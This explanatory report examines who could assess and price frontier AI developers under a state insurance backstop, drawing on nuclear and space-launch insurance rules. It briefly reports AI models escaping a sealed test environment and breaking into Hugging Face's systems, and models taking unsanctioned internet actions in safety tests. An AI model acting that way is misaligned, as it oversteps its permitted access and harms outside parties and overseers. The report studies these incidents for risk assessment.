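# Who could underwrite frontier AI developers for a state insurance backstop

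## What would an underwriter for a state backstop have to judge?

In an insurance contract, the insurer takes a fee, called the premium, and promises to pay the policyholder's losses if a specified event occurs. The insurer can afford this because it sells thousands of policies and most policyholders don't make a claim in a given year. Underwriting is deciding whether to cover a risk, on what conditions and at what price. Insurers also buy insurance for themselves, which is called reinsurance. For example, a company that has covered too many houses on one stretch of coast pays another company to take part of the losses from a hurricane.

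For very large risks, several parties divide the loss into layers, each a band between a lower and an upper amount that one party agrees to pay. The insured firm or its private insurer bears the first layer, called the retention, and the next party pays only when the loss exceeds it. For a few risks, such as nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks, governments have promised to pay losses above what private insurance and industry funds cover. This top layer is called a backstop. Several authors now propose one for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. If a government agreed, someone would have to judge how risky each developer is and what it should pay.

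### The layers in the AI proposals

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a prominent report, sketches a tower of cover in which the private sector pays first and the government absorbs the excess. Its 37 authors work for insurers, brokers, universities and AI companies, among others. The lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance and so has a commercial interest in the report's case for more of it.

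Two months later, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put dollar amounts on the tower in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Private insurance would cover roughly $500 million, an industry pool would add an amount in the low tens of billions, and the federal government would stand behind both. CSIS credits these figures to Trout and colleagues, but they call the proportions of their tower illustrative, and the $500 million in their text refers to the first layer of the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 US law on nuclear accidents. Both papers take their order of payment from that law, and neither derives its amounts from an estimate of AI losses.

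Suppose the pool holds $20 billion. Three losses of different sizes would then fall as follows.

| Total loss | Private cover | Industry pool | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | nothing | nothing |
| $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | nothing |
| $60 billion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $39.5 billion |

In the nuclear model, most of the pool is collected only after an accident, through assessments on every firm in the industry. Five developers sharing a $20 billion pool would owe $4 billion each, quite possibly just as investors were pulling out of AI companies, and the developer that caused the disaster might have no money left. CSIS still prefers this design because federal money is used only after industry money runs out, so firms keep a reason to prevent losses. Trout and colleagues describe the US terrorism programme as a straight subsidy by comparison,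 and cite evidence that it has produced moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss.

The middle layer can also cover recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposed an industry pool for these losses, sitting between compulsory private liability insurance for frontier developers and federal reinsurance for the rarest and largest losses. Such a pool would pay often and build up a claims record. The pool in the CSIS version might go decades without paying anything, so its underwriter would learn very little from its accounts.

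### How far private cover reaches now

Developers cannot buy anything close to these amounts. OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, according to an October 2025 *Financial Times* report cited by CSIS. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* mentions a second person familiar with the policy, who put the sum much lower. CSIS reports that specialist AI insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times the larger figure for OpenAI's policy, to settle a single copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

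In October 2026 Anthropic described the gap to investors in the prospectus for its share sale. The prospectus has 93 pages of risk factors, by Ortutay's count (2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They include the possibility that advanced systems without adequate safeguards "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic warned that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for harm on the scale an AI incident could cause (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or the expertise to cover the harm (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Lawyers write risk factors to protect a company from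 its own shareholders, so they tend to name every danger, and the passage is not a measurement of the risk. A government can borrow money to make up for a lack of capacity, but it can't acquire the expertise to judge a frontier developer in the same way.

Much of the insurers' caution comes from accumulation risk, the risk that one event causes claims on many policies at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. A defect in one model could therefore produce losses at thousands of businesses in the same week, and an insurer would not spread that risk by covering more businesses that use the same model.

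The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market should grow as it did for cyber risk. Their argument is most persuasive for ordinary claims, and less so for a loss of $60 billion. CSIS replies that if they are right, a backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But a free or underpriced backstop can encourage risk-taking for years before anyone claims on it.

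No government is known to have adopted an AI backstop by early December 2026. CSIS recommends only that Congress prepare one, and wants loss data first. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reported in September that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had ruled out making the government a "liability shield" for AI companies. A month later, Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. China has come somewhat closer to a backstop. In March 2026, four of its government bodies issued guidelines that call for risk-reserve systems to support insurance in priority technologies, including AI. CSIS describes the guidelines as meant to speed adoption, and they contain no promise to pay for a catastrophe caused by a frontier developer.

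A refusal like Bessent's may not hold once a disaster happens. Trout and colleagues argue that governments cannot credibly refuse in advance to pay for a disaster, because they will rescue critical industries and aid the public anyway. If that is right, taxpayers already bear the top layer of losses, and developers pay nothing for that cover.

### Six tasks

An underwriter for a state backstop would have to decide whether to admit a developer, assess its hazards, estimate the losses, set the price, monitor the developer during the policy, and investigate claims.

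The state has the most leverage when it decides whether to admit a developer. According to Trout and colleagues, the conditions a government could set in exchange for the backstop include security requirements, transparency mandates and premium contributions. The underwriter would also have to check that a developer could pay its share of the pool. Refusing a developer is hard. Under a voluntary scheme, the riskiest developers have the most reason to join and careful ones may stay out, which insurers call adverse selection. Under a compulsory scheme, refusing cover amounts to shutting the company down, which is more a regulator's decision than an insurer's.

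The assessor of hazards has to know what the models can do, how well the safeguards hold, and how the company behaves when a rival is about to release something better. Much of this danger arises before a product is released. CSIS recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test with their guardrails off escaped their sealed environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An assessor who examined only released products would have missed this. Outsiders struggle to assess even released models. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June that restricted releases and saturated public benchmarks leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

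Estimating how much those hazards could cost requires different people. An engineer who can defeat a model's safeguards may not know what a week without electricity costs a region. Someone must also decide which losses the contract covers. Trout and colleagues suggest that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce US output by several trillion dollars if it set off a wider slowdown. A backstop that covered only direct damage would be a far smaller commitment than one that covered the slowdown.

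The state must also decide how to turn the risk estimate into a price. A private insurer adds its expenses and a return on the capital it must hold. A state could leave those out, charge extra to discourage risk, or charge less to help the industry grow. It must then divide the total charge among developers. A flat charge is the same for careful and careless developers, while a risk-based premium rises with each developer's assessed risk and so gives the developer a reason to lower that risk.

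Annual visits suit a factory, but an underwriter would have to monitor an AI developer more often. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI agents can finish alone doubles about every four months, which makes an eightfold increase over a 12-month policy. A developer assessed in January may be running quite different models by autumn. A useful policy would require the developer to report each new model and would let the underwriter change the terms midway.

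The first step in a claim is to decide whether a qualifying event has happened. In the US terrorism insurance programme, the Treasury secretary certifies this. CSIS wants any AI statute to define in advance what kind of model failure and what size of loss would qualify, and who would certify the event. It cites the drug company Merck, whose dispute with its insurers over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack involved roughly $1.4 billion and ended only in January 2024. Investigators must then establish the cause. They need logs of what the system received and did, and perhaps the chance to run the model again. The developer holds both the logs and the model. After the July break-in, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published in September.

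One body doesn't have to do all six tasks. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to help with pricing, distribution and claims even where the government supplies most of the money. There is also a case for separating some tasks, since an assessor who approved a developer's safeguards has little incentive to find later that they never worked. The drawback is that the people who set the premium then rely on a summary from the people who examined the model.

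### Pricing a $100 billion layer

In a simple case, the state covers a layer of $100 billion and any qualifying event exhausts it. The payment is then fixed, so the expected annual cost is $100 billion multiplied by the probability of an event in a given year. The table also shows each developer's share if five split that cost equally, and the chance that four years would pass without an event.

| Annual probability | Expected annual cost | Share for each of five developers | Chance of four quiet years |
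|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $2 million | 99.96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $20 million | 99.6% |
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $200 million | 96.1% |

Developers could probably afford even the largest of these premiums. Anthropic alone reported about $16.3 billion of revenue for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. The smallest premium, $2 million a year, would be too small to change how a company of that size trains a model. If the true probability is 1 in 100 and the state charges for 1 in 10,000, it subsidizes the industry by $990 million a year. No premium in the table would build a fund in time. Even at $1 billion a year, the state would need a century to save enough for one payment, so it would have to borrow. The premium's main purpose is to make developers bear the cost of their own risk, and it does that only if the estimated probability is roughly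 right.

An underwriter cannot get the probability from loss history. OpenAI released ChatGPT four years ago, and no AI event since then has caused losses near $100 billion. That outcome was nearly certain under all three probabilities, as the last column shows. Someone who first gave each probability a 33.3 percent chance of being right would now give the highest one 32.5 percent. It would take about 300 years without such a loss to make an annual rate of 1 in 100 implausible by the usual 5 percent standard, and about 3,000 years to do the same for 1 in 1,000.

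Waiting would not help much anyway, because AI keeps changing. Cyber insurers already have a mild form of this problem. Tracey-Lee Kus, who runs Aon's Global Broking Centre, told a conference in April 2026 that their pricing "rests on historical claims data" and that they underwrite on 12-month policies, Insurance Times reported. Trout and colleagues note that claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, and by then many of its lessons about AI are out of date.

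Smaller losses are more common, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often large ones will occur. CSIS lists AI losses and claims ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. An analyst who fitted a curve to these figures could get almost any frequency for a $100 billion loss, depending on the shape of the curve they chose.

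Test results are better evidence of hazard, but an underwriter would still have to use them to estimate the probability of a loss. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs, or about 8 percent. Nobody knows how to derive the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss from that rate.

So the number has to come from judgment. Experts can do some of this well, such as describing the ways a disaster could happen and estimating the cost of each. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes that it run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Experts can also rank developers, because judging which of two companies guards its models better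 is much easier than estimating how often either will cause a catastrophe. A government could use these rankings by setting the total charge as a matter of policy and asking its assessors only to divide it among developers.

Experts are poor at judging the absolute probability of a qualifying event, and breaking the problem into parts does not fix this. If an event requires four things to go wrong in turn, and the estimate for each is off by a factor of three in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 81, which is nearly the whole gap between the top and bottom rows of the table. Independent errors would partly cancel, but experts' errors are not independent, because they read the same papers and test the same models. It is also impossible to check afterwards who was well calibrated, because the event may not occur in a lifetime under any of the three rates.

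A forecast may also concern the wrong event. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Spread evenly, that is a little over 1 percent a year, which seems to match the bottom row. The figure is a reason for alarm, but an underwriter could not use it to set a rate for a policy that starts next January. Hubinger was speaking of future superintelligence and considers the risk from current models low, and after extinction no one would be left to file a claim.

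### Five tests for any candidate

Five tests apply to anyone who might take on any of the six tasks: technical skill, access to information, money at stake, independence, and accountability to the public.

Technical skill means being able to find a dangerous capability or weak safeguard that the developer has missed or played down. This is getting harder. Ortutay reported that Anthropic told investors AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" now that the company's models contribute to its research. An outside assessor starts with less knowledge of the models than the developer has.

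An underwriter would need access to unreleased models, internal test results, incident logs and the staff who can explain them. A legal right to this access is better than a voluntary arrangement, which a developer can end when the findings become unwelcome. The state also holds some of the relevant information. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons or mount cyberattacks, since no private evaluator could produce them.

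The main advantage of insurers is that they have money at stake. Trout and colleagues complain that firms selling AI audits and assurance lose too little when they are wrong, whereas an insurer pays for its mistakes. But the insurer's stake has to be in the layer of losses it is judging. An insurer that covers only the first $500 million loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to study the difference, which is what the state pays for. Having money at stake also doesn't guarantee diligence. CSIS cites work by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover rather than on their customers' security.

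An assessor's independence depends partly on who pays it and where its staff hope to work next. Governments also have interests. CSIS describes AI insurance policy as a form of industrial policy, and a ministry that wants its national companies to beat foreign rivals has a reason to prefer low premiums.

Accountability matters because the probability in the table will remain a judgment, and the public will pay if it is wrong. CSIS admits some unease about letting insurers set safety standards, since voters cannot remove them and no rule requires them to consider the public's losses as well as their own. It responds that legislatures have often been too slow, and that in cybersecurity only insurers kept pace with the technology. Speed is a fair defence of a company that risks its own capital, but when taxpayers' money is at risk, someone must also be able to explain to a legislature why the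 premium was $100 million and not $1 billion, and a developer that loses its cover needs somewhere to appeal.

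## How do nuclear and space-launch regulators decide how much insurance a licensee needs?

Two US agencies already decide how much liability insurance a company must hold before it may do something dangerous. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, takes most of its amounts from a fixed schedule. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches, calculates an amount for each licence by simulating what could go wrong. In both industries Congress has at some point promised public money for claims above the private insurance, so the agency that sets the insurance requirement also decides where the taxpayer's share begins.

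### The NRC's schedule

When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, electricity companies were wary of building reactors because one accident could bring claims larger than they could pay. Insurers were also wary, so they pooled their capacity and offered $60 million of cover, when no other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021, *The Price-Anderson Act*, prepared by the consultancy ICF for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to send to Congress). The government promised up to $500 million more, and the Act capped the industry's total liability. Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, while supporters say the Act gives victims a surer source of money than an ordinary lawsuit would (Congressional Research Service, 2025, *Price-Anderson Act*).

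The NRC's insurance rules are in Part 140 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The requirements below come from the eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, as of August 2026, and the indemnity figures come from Arceneaux and colleagues. Thermal power is the heat a reactor produces, roughly three times its electrical output.

| Size of reactor | Insurance the NRC requires | Federal indemnity above it |
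|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kilowatts thermal | $1 million | $500 million |
| 10 kilowatts to 1 megawatt thermal | $1.5 million | $500 million |
| 1 to 10 megawatts thermal | $2.5 million | $500 million |
| Over 10 megawatts thermal, under 100 megawatts electric | $4.5 million to $74 million, by formula | $486 million to $500 million |
| 100 megawatts electric or more | $500 million, plus a share of an industry pool | None |

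Under the formula in the fourth row, from section 140.12, the NRC multiplies the reactor's maximum thermal power in kilowatts by $185, and then by a population factor between 1 and 2. To find the factor, it draws a circle around the plant with a radius in miles equal to the square root of the thermal power in megawatts. For each town or district at least partly inside the circle, it divides the population by the square of the distance from the reactor in miles, then adds up the results. A total of 1,000 or less gives a factor of 1, and a total above 9,000 gives a factor of 2, with four steps in between.

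For example, a reactor of 250 megawatts thermal has a base amount of $46.25 million and a radius of just under 16 miles. A town of 20,000 people four miles away adds 1,250 to the total, and a city of 90,000 ten miles away adds 900. The total of 2,150 gives a factor of 1.2, so the licensee needs $55.5 million of cover. If a city of 300,000 stood five miles away, the factor would be 2 and the formula would give $92.5 million, but the requirement is capped at $74 million.

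This calculation uses the plant's heat output and the number of people living nearby. It leaves out the likelihood of an accident, so two plants of the same size on the same site need the same cover even if one is run badly. The rule dates from 1960 and still names the 1950 census as a source, though it allows later data. The $74 million ceiling equals the most that insurers offered in 1966, or about $584 million in 2019 dollars.

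Fixed size limits can also give odd results. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water. Together they would produce 462 megawatts, but each falls below the 100-megawatt limit. According to the Congressional Research Service, the whole plant would therefore need at most $74 million of insurance and would owe nothing to the industry pool. *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 Report to Congress* (Doane, 2021), written by the NRC's top staff official, acknowledged that this could be a problem if one event damaged several units, and concluded that the NRC could fix it by changing its own rules. An AI regulator that set insurance by the computing power behind each model would face the same difficulty with a developer that ran many models just under the limit.

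The NRC does not calculate how much insurance a large reactor needs. The Price-Anderson Act, in the text published by OpenJurist, requires the licensee to carry the maximum liability insurance available from private sources. Insurers decide how much to offer, and the NRC writes that figure, now $500 million per site, into its rule. Insurers have not offered much more in real terms as they gained experience. Their first $60 million was worth about $546 million in 2019 dollars, more than the $450 million they were offering when Arceneaux and colleagues wrote.

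The licensee must then prove that it has the cover. It can file a copy of the policy with a certificate from the insurers or, if it relies on its own resources, three years of audited accounts. Once the NRC approves the proof, it adds a provision to the licence. The NRC can suspend or revoke the licence if it later finds the cover inadequate.

### The pool that pays after an accident

If an accident at a large reactor causes more than $500 million of damage to the public, the operators of all large reactors in the country contribute toward the excess. They owe up to $158.026 million per reactor for each accident, in instalments of no more than $24.714 million a year. With 95 reactors taking part, the pool comes to about $15 billion. Adding the first $500 million brings the total to $15.5 billion. If the money looks likely to run out, a 5 percent surcharge raises the total to about $16.3 billion.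 Collecting the full amount would take more than six years at the maximum annual rate, so some victims could wait years to be paid.

Licensees pay this money only after an accident, so the NRC checks every year that each one could pay its share. As proof, it accepts a bond, a letter of credit, securities in escrow, or a certified statement showing that the licensee could raise the cash within three months. If a licensee fails to pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf and take a lien on all the licensee's property. If the licensee can afford to repay the NRC but doesn't do so within 120 days, the NRC can suspend its licence. An AI pool would need similar powers and would have far fewer members to collect from.

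The Price-Anderson Act is the best-known model for an AI backstop, but Doane notes that its federal indemnity for large reactors effectively ended in 1982, because the industry's own layers of coverage had grown large enough to replace it. If damage exceeded $16.3 billion, the Act commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it thinks necessary, but the Act doesn't specify a source of funds. Proposals that cite Price-Anderson as a precedent for a federal layer above an AI pool would therefore give AI developers a formal backstop that large reactors no longer have.

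The indemnity still covers smaller reactors and some other nuclear facilities, and the NRC charges a fee for it. The highest rate is $30 a year for each 1,000 kilowatts of thermal power, and it falls in steps to $6 as the indemnity shrinks. The 250-megawatt reactor in the example above would pay $7,500 a year for about $500 million of government cover. That would be a fair price if the chance of losing the whole amount were about 1 in 67,000 a year, but the fee does not depend on any assessment of the plant. Congress wrote the $30 rate into the Act, and the NRC was still using its 1977 schedule when Arceneaux and colleagues reported in 2021. Large reactors that back their share of the pool with a certified financial statement pay $1,000 a year, because the NRC would have to step in if they defaulted.

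### Who prices the risk

The NRC lets American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the only pool that writes nuclear liability insurance in the United States, set the price of the first $500 million of coverage. ANI issues the policies and handles the claims, and each of its member companies (23 in 2019) pays a fixed share of any loss. In 2019 the members kept 66 percent of the risk, the nuclear operators' own mutual took 27 percent, and reinsurers around the world took the rest.

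Arceneaux and colleagues, whose chapter on insurance comes largely from ANI itself, list what goes into a reactor's premium. ANI considers the reactor's type, purpose (power, testing or research), size and location, and whether a containment structure fully encloses it. Size and location usually matter most. A large reactor near a city with expensive property costs more to insure than a small one in the countryside, and ANI also looks at local earthquake risk and weather. It then compares each reactor's operating history, including radioactive releases, abnormal events and performance under NRC regulation, with that of every other reactor it insures. Reactors that do well get a credit and those that do badly pay an added charge, which is the main way a careful operator pays less than a careless one.

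ANI employs engineers to collect this information. They inspect plants for underwriting and rating, recommend ways to reduce losses and help investigate claims, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety*. Their visits supplement inspections by the NRC and by an industry body. ANI gains a good deal from the NRC's work, because NRC inspectors have legal access to the plants and the agency grades their findings by how much they raise the risk of an accident. An insurer of AI developers has no comparable inspection record to start from.

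The average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. ANI does not base its prices on loss data because there are too few losses. Arceneaux and colleagues write that actuarial assessments "are not possible" and that underwriters rely mainly on judgment.

To make up for this, ANI charges a cautious premium and returns part of it later. It puts about 75 percent of each premium into a reserve fund that can be used only for claims and the costs of handling them. After ten years, ANI refunds a portion that depends on the whole industry's claims. In 2018 it returned just over $53 million, or 92 percent of the reserve premiums for 2008. If the original premium was too high, operators mostly lose the use of their money for ten years and the investment income on it, which the insurers keep. AI developers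 and insurers who disagree about the risk might agree on a premium more easily under a similar plan. But the refunds would correct only the price of ordinary claims, because insurers can learn little about the risk of rare, extreme losses from ten quiet years.

The law also makes it easier for insurers to commit $500 million to one site. An operator's policy covers anyone else who may have contributed to the accident, except the federal government, and other US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. ANI argues that without this, suppliers would all want their own cover and its members would face claims on several policies from one accident, so they would commit less to each policy. An AI scheme would need a similar rule to limit accumulation risk, since a faulty model could otherwise lead to claims against the developer, its cloud provider and thousands of its customers.

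ANI's judgment affects only about 3 percent of the $15.5 billion. For the pool that makes up the rest, ANI charged every reactor a flat $30,000 in 2019 to cover administration and a limited promise to pay if operators default. Nobody adjusts a reactor's $158 million share for its safety record. Arceneaux and colleagues concede that a cap on liability can weaken incentives, because an operator may owe the same amount for a very large release as for a smaller one.

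### Claims paid and accidents modelled

Between 1957 and 2018, ANI recorded 243 incidents that led or might have led to claims. It spent about $371 million investigating them and defending lawsuits. These expenses were nearly two and a half times its payments to claimants, so the payments came to roughly $150 million and the total to a little over $520 million. Ten class actions accounted for $291 million of the expenses.

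The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and litigation, well within the first layer. No US accident has reached the second layer. The cleanup cost about $973 million, but liability insurance doesn't pay for damage to the operator's own site. The NRC responded by requiring separate property insurance, now at least $1.06 billion for each site.

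Most of the other claims came from workers exposed to radiation or from neighbours who blamed routine releases for illness or falling property values. This record helps an insurer estimate what such lawsuits cost to defend, but it is very little help in estimating how often a major release would happen or how much it would cost.

Engineers estimate the risk of a nuclear accident using probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into steps and estimates the chance of each. They begin with an event that could start an accident, such as a loss of power from the grid, and then estimate how likely each safety system is to fail. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years, each of its two backup generators fails once in 50 attempts, and crews fail to restore power in time once in 10 attempts. If the failures are independent, the reactor core overheats through this sequence about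 once in 500,000 years. Engineers repeat this for many sequences, then estimate whether the containment would hold, where the wind would carry the radioactive material, and what evacuation and cleanup would cost.

Arceneaux and colleagues collected results for eight reactors at five plants. The table gives five of them, with costs in 2019 dollars. The last column is the cost of the accident multiplied by its frequency.

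| Reactor | Offsite cost of the costliest modelled accident | Modelled frequency | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi 2 | $56.8 billion | Once in 139,000 years | $409,000 |
| Indian Point 2 | $42.2 billion | Once in 1.5 million years | $27,000 |
| Waterford 3 | $29.7 billion | Once in 532,000 years | $56,000 |
| Sequoyah 1 | $11.96 billion | Once in 155,000 years | $77,000 |
| Nine Mile Point 1 | $6.05 billion | Once in 324,000 years | $19,000 |

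An underwriter for a state backstop needs estimates like these. The modelled accident at Fermi 2 would exceed the industry's $16.3 billion by about $40 billion, and at the modelled frequency that excess would cost an average of about $290,000 a year. The industry's money would cover the accident at Nine Mile Point 1, so the government would pay nothing. A state could therefore charge Fermi 2 a substantial premium for this accident and Nine Mile Point 1 nothing. The United States has been able to do this for years but has never linked the industry's layers to these models.

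One weakness of these figures is that the operators prepared them for their own licence renewal applications, although the NRC also has independent risk models for each plant. Each figure also covers only one accident, so a full premium would have to include the others. The biggest weakness is the assumption that failures are independent. In the example above, suppose a flood that cuts off grid power and disables both generators happens once in 10,000 years. If crews again fail once in 10 attempts, the core overheats once in 100,000 years from floods alone, five times as often as in the original sequence.

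Something like this happened at the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan in 2011. An earthquake cut off the grid, and about 40 minutes later a tsunami damaged many of the generators and some of the batteries. Three reactor cores melted. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage at more than $200 billion, including reputational losses and the cost of replacing power from idle nuclear plants. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that put damage to the public at more than $90 billion. Arceneaux and colleagues do not expect a US accident to cost as much as Fukushima, but they accept that the worst accidents could cost more than the industry's funds.

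### The FAA's calculation for each launch licence

The FAA bases its insurance requirement on an accident model. An applicant for a launch licence submits technical information, and the agency has 90 days to determine the "maximum probable loss", the largest loss it can reasonably expect the launch to cause. Under the eCFR's *Financial Responsibility*, a loss counts as reasonably expected if its probability is at least 1 in 10 million for harm to the public, or at least 1 in 100,000 for harm to government property and personnel. The applicant must report any changes, and the FAA can revise the maximum probable loss until the licensed activity is over.

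The calculation resembles a nuclear risk assessment. The FAA estimates how a rocket could fail, where the debris would fall and how many people it would hit. In the mid-2010s it adopted catastrophe modelling, the insurance industry's method of simulating tens of thousands of scenarios to estimate how likely losses of each size are. It then finds the loss at the threshold probability. Tens of thousands of equally likely runs are too few to measure a probability of 1 in 10 million, so the result depends heavily on the failure rates that the modellers assume.

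The FAA values each casualty at $3 million, a figure it has used since 1986. If the simulation gives 33 casualties at the threshold, the maximum probable loss is $99 million, not counting property damage. Results of around $100 million are common, according to the FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), a report by representatives of the launch industry and its insurers. The Federal Emergency Management Agency valued a life at $7.5 million in 2020, which would put the same 33 casualties at about $248 million.

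A launch company must carry insurance up to the maximum probable loss, subject to caps. The cap for claims by the public is $500 million or the most that the world market offers at a reasonable cost, whichever is less. The cap for government property is $100 million. A federal layer covers public claims above the company's insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, which inflation has since more than doubled. Congress would probably have to pass a law before the government could pay. The rules set no premium for this layer. SpaceNews reported that the annual defence bill extended it to September 2028.

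The FAA chose the 1-in-10-million threshold largely for the amount of insurance it would require. When the agency proposed the rule in 1996, it estimated that the chance of a launch from a federal site hurting a member of the public was no more than about 1 in a million. With a threshold of 1 in a million, the calculated loss would have been zero and companies would have needed no insurance. The FAA did not believe Congress wanted that, so it picked a threshold ten times lower that would yield "a reasonable and measurable amount". The rulemaking committee quotes this passage to argue that the threshold has no actuarial basis.

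The committee wants to raise the threshold to 1 in a million, which would reduce its members' insurance costs. It points out that about 1,000 US launches since 1986 have injured no uninvolved member of the public. That is a good safety record, but it includes too few launches to distinguish a risk of 1 in a million from 1 in 10 million. By the usual 5 percent standard, it only rules out an injury rate much above 1 in 330 launches.

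The committee's complaints about secrecy are stronger. The FAA relies on software from a single contractor, and it refused the committee full access to the contractor's reports. The committee understands that only a few FAA employees can run the software and analyse the results. It asked the agency to publish its method and pay an independent party to check it. Companies that can't see how the FAA calculates their insurance requirement can't tell which changes to a rocket or launch site would lower it, so they have less reason to make those changes.

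The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has criticized the FAA's method. Its early report *Commercial Space Launches* found that the government's potential cost was unclear because it depended partly on how the FAA calculated the maximum probable loss. If that figure is too low, federal coverage starts at too small a loss. GAO recommended that the FAA review the method periodically, and the FAA quotes this recommendation in its *CSLCA Section102 Report to Congress*. After the FAA changed its method, GAO (2018) found that the agency had not reconsidered the probability thresholds, which determine how companies and the government divide the risk. A new model can produce a different dollar figure at the same threshold. The public threshold was still 1 in 10 million in July 2026. When GAO first examined the issue, no claim had exceeded a launch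 company's insurance, so experience had not shown whether the FAA's figures were too high or too low.

### An AI regulator on either model

An AI regulator modelled on the NRC could begin work without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. It would license frontier developers and require each to buy as much liability cover as insurers would sell and to guarantee a share of an industry pool. It could adjust the requirement using rough measures of exposure, such as computing power and number of users, much as section 140.12 uses a reactor's heat output and the nearby population. The private layer would be small at first, because on CSIS's figures specialist AI insurers offer each customer at most a tenth of what ANI provides for a nuclear site.

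A regulator modeled on the NRC would do several of an underwriter's jobs, such as deciding which developers to admit, monitoring them, and checking that they could pay. It would not price the state's layer, because the NRC has never had to set such a price by assessing a plant. Private insurers would not price that layer either if they followed ANI and priced only the first. The government would have to explicitly assign someone that task or charge every developer the same.

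A regulator modelled on the FAA would calculate a maximum probable loss for each new model and set the required insurance from it. This fits AI better in one respect, because the requirement would change with the technology. But 90 days is a long time for a determination, since at the pace Trout and colleagues estimate, the length of task AI agents can complete would grow by nearly 70 percent in that time.

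The greater difficulty is the lack of an accepted model of an AI catastrophe. The FAA can use physics to estimate where rocket debris would fall, and it can look up where people live. Nuclear engineers have failure records for pumps and generators, and plant designs change slowly. An AI regulator would have no agreed list of the events that could start a disaster and no reliable failure rates for safeguards. A safeguard that has withstood a thousand attacks can fail everywhere at once after someone publishes a way around it, much as one flood can disable every generator at a plant. The regulator could still choose a threshold and calculate a figure, but the FAA's experience suggests that it would adjust the threshold until the figure looked acceptable. It would do better to admit that the amount was a policy choice.

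Both agencies also depend on their power to withhold a licence. The FAA can fine a company, and in 2024 it proposed $633,009 in penalties against SpaceX over two launches, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). A large company can absorb a fine of that size much more easily than an order to stop flying. The law that lets the FAA ground rockets also requires it to promote the launch industry, which may make it reluctant to use that power. If an AI agency had no licensing power, a developer could ignore its insurance requirement and keep training models. The licence requirement would also have to apply early enough. A reactor needs a licence before it operates and a rocket needs one before it launches, but a licence required only for the public release of a model would have come too late for the July break-in at Hugging Face.

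## Could government AI safety institutes assess the developers?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test the most capable AI models, sometimes before release. They already do some of the hazard assessment that an underwriter would need. But they rely on developers' consent to see unreleased models, and an underwriter would still need several more steps to turn their test results into a premium.

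### What the institutes do, and whether developers can refuse

As prime minister, Rishi Sunak set up AISI in November 2023. Jones (2026) says in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that it is now a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is therefore part of a ministry and lacks a regulator's power to demand a model. In September 2025 AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations", and it has since announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

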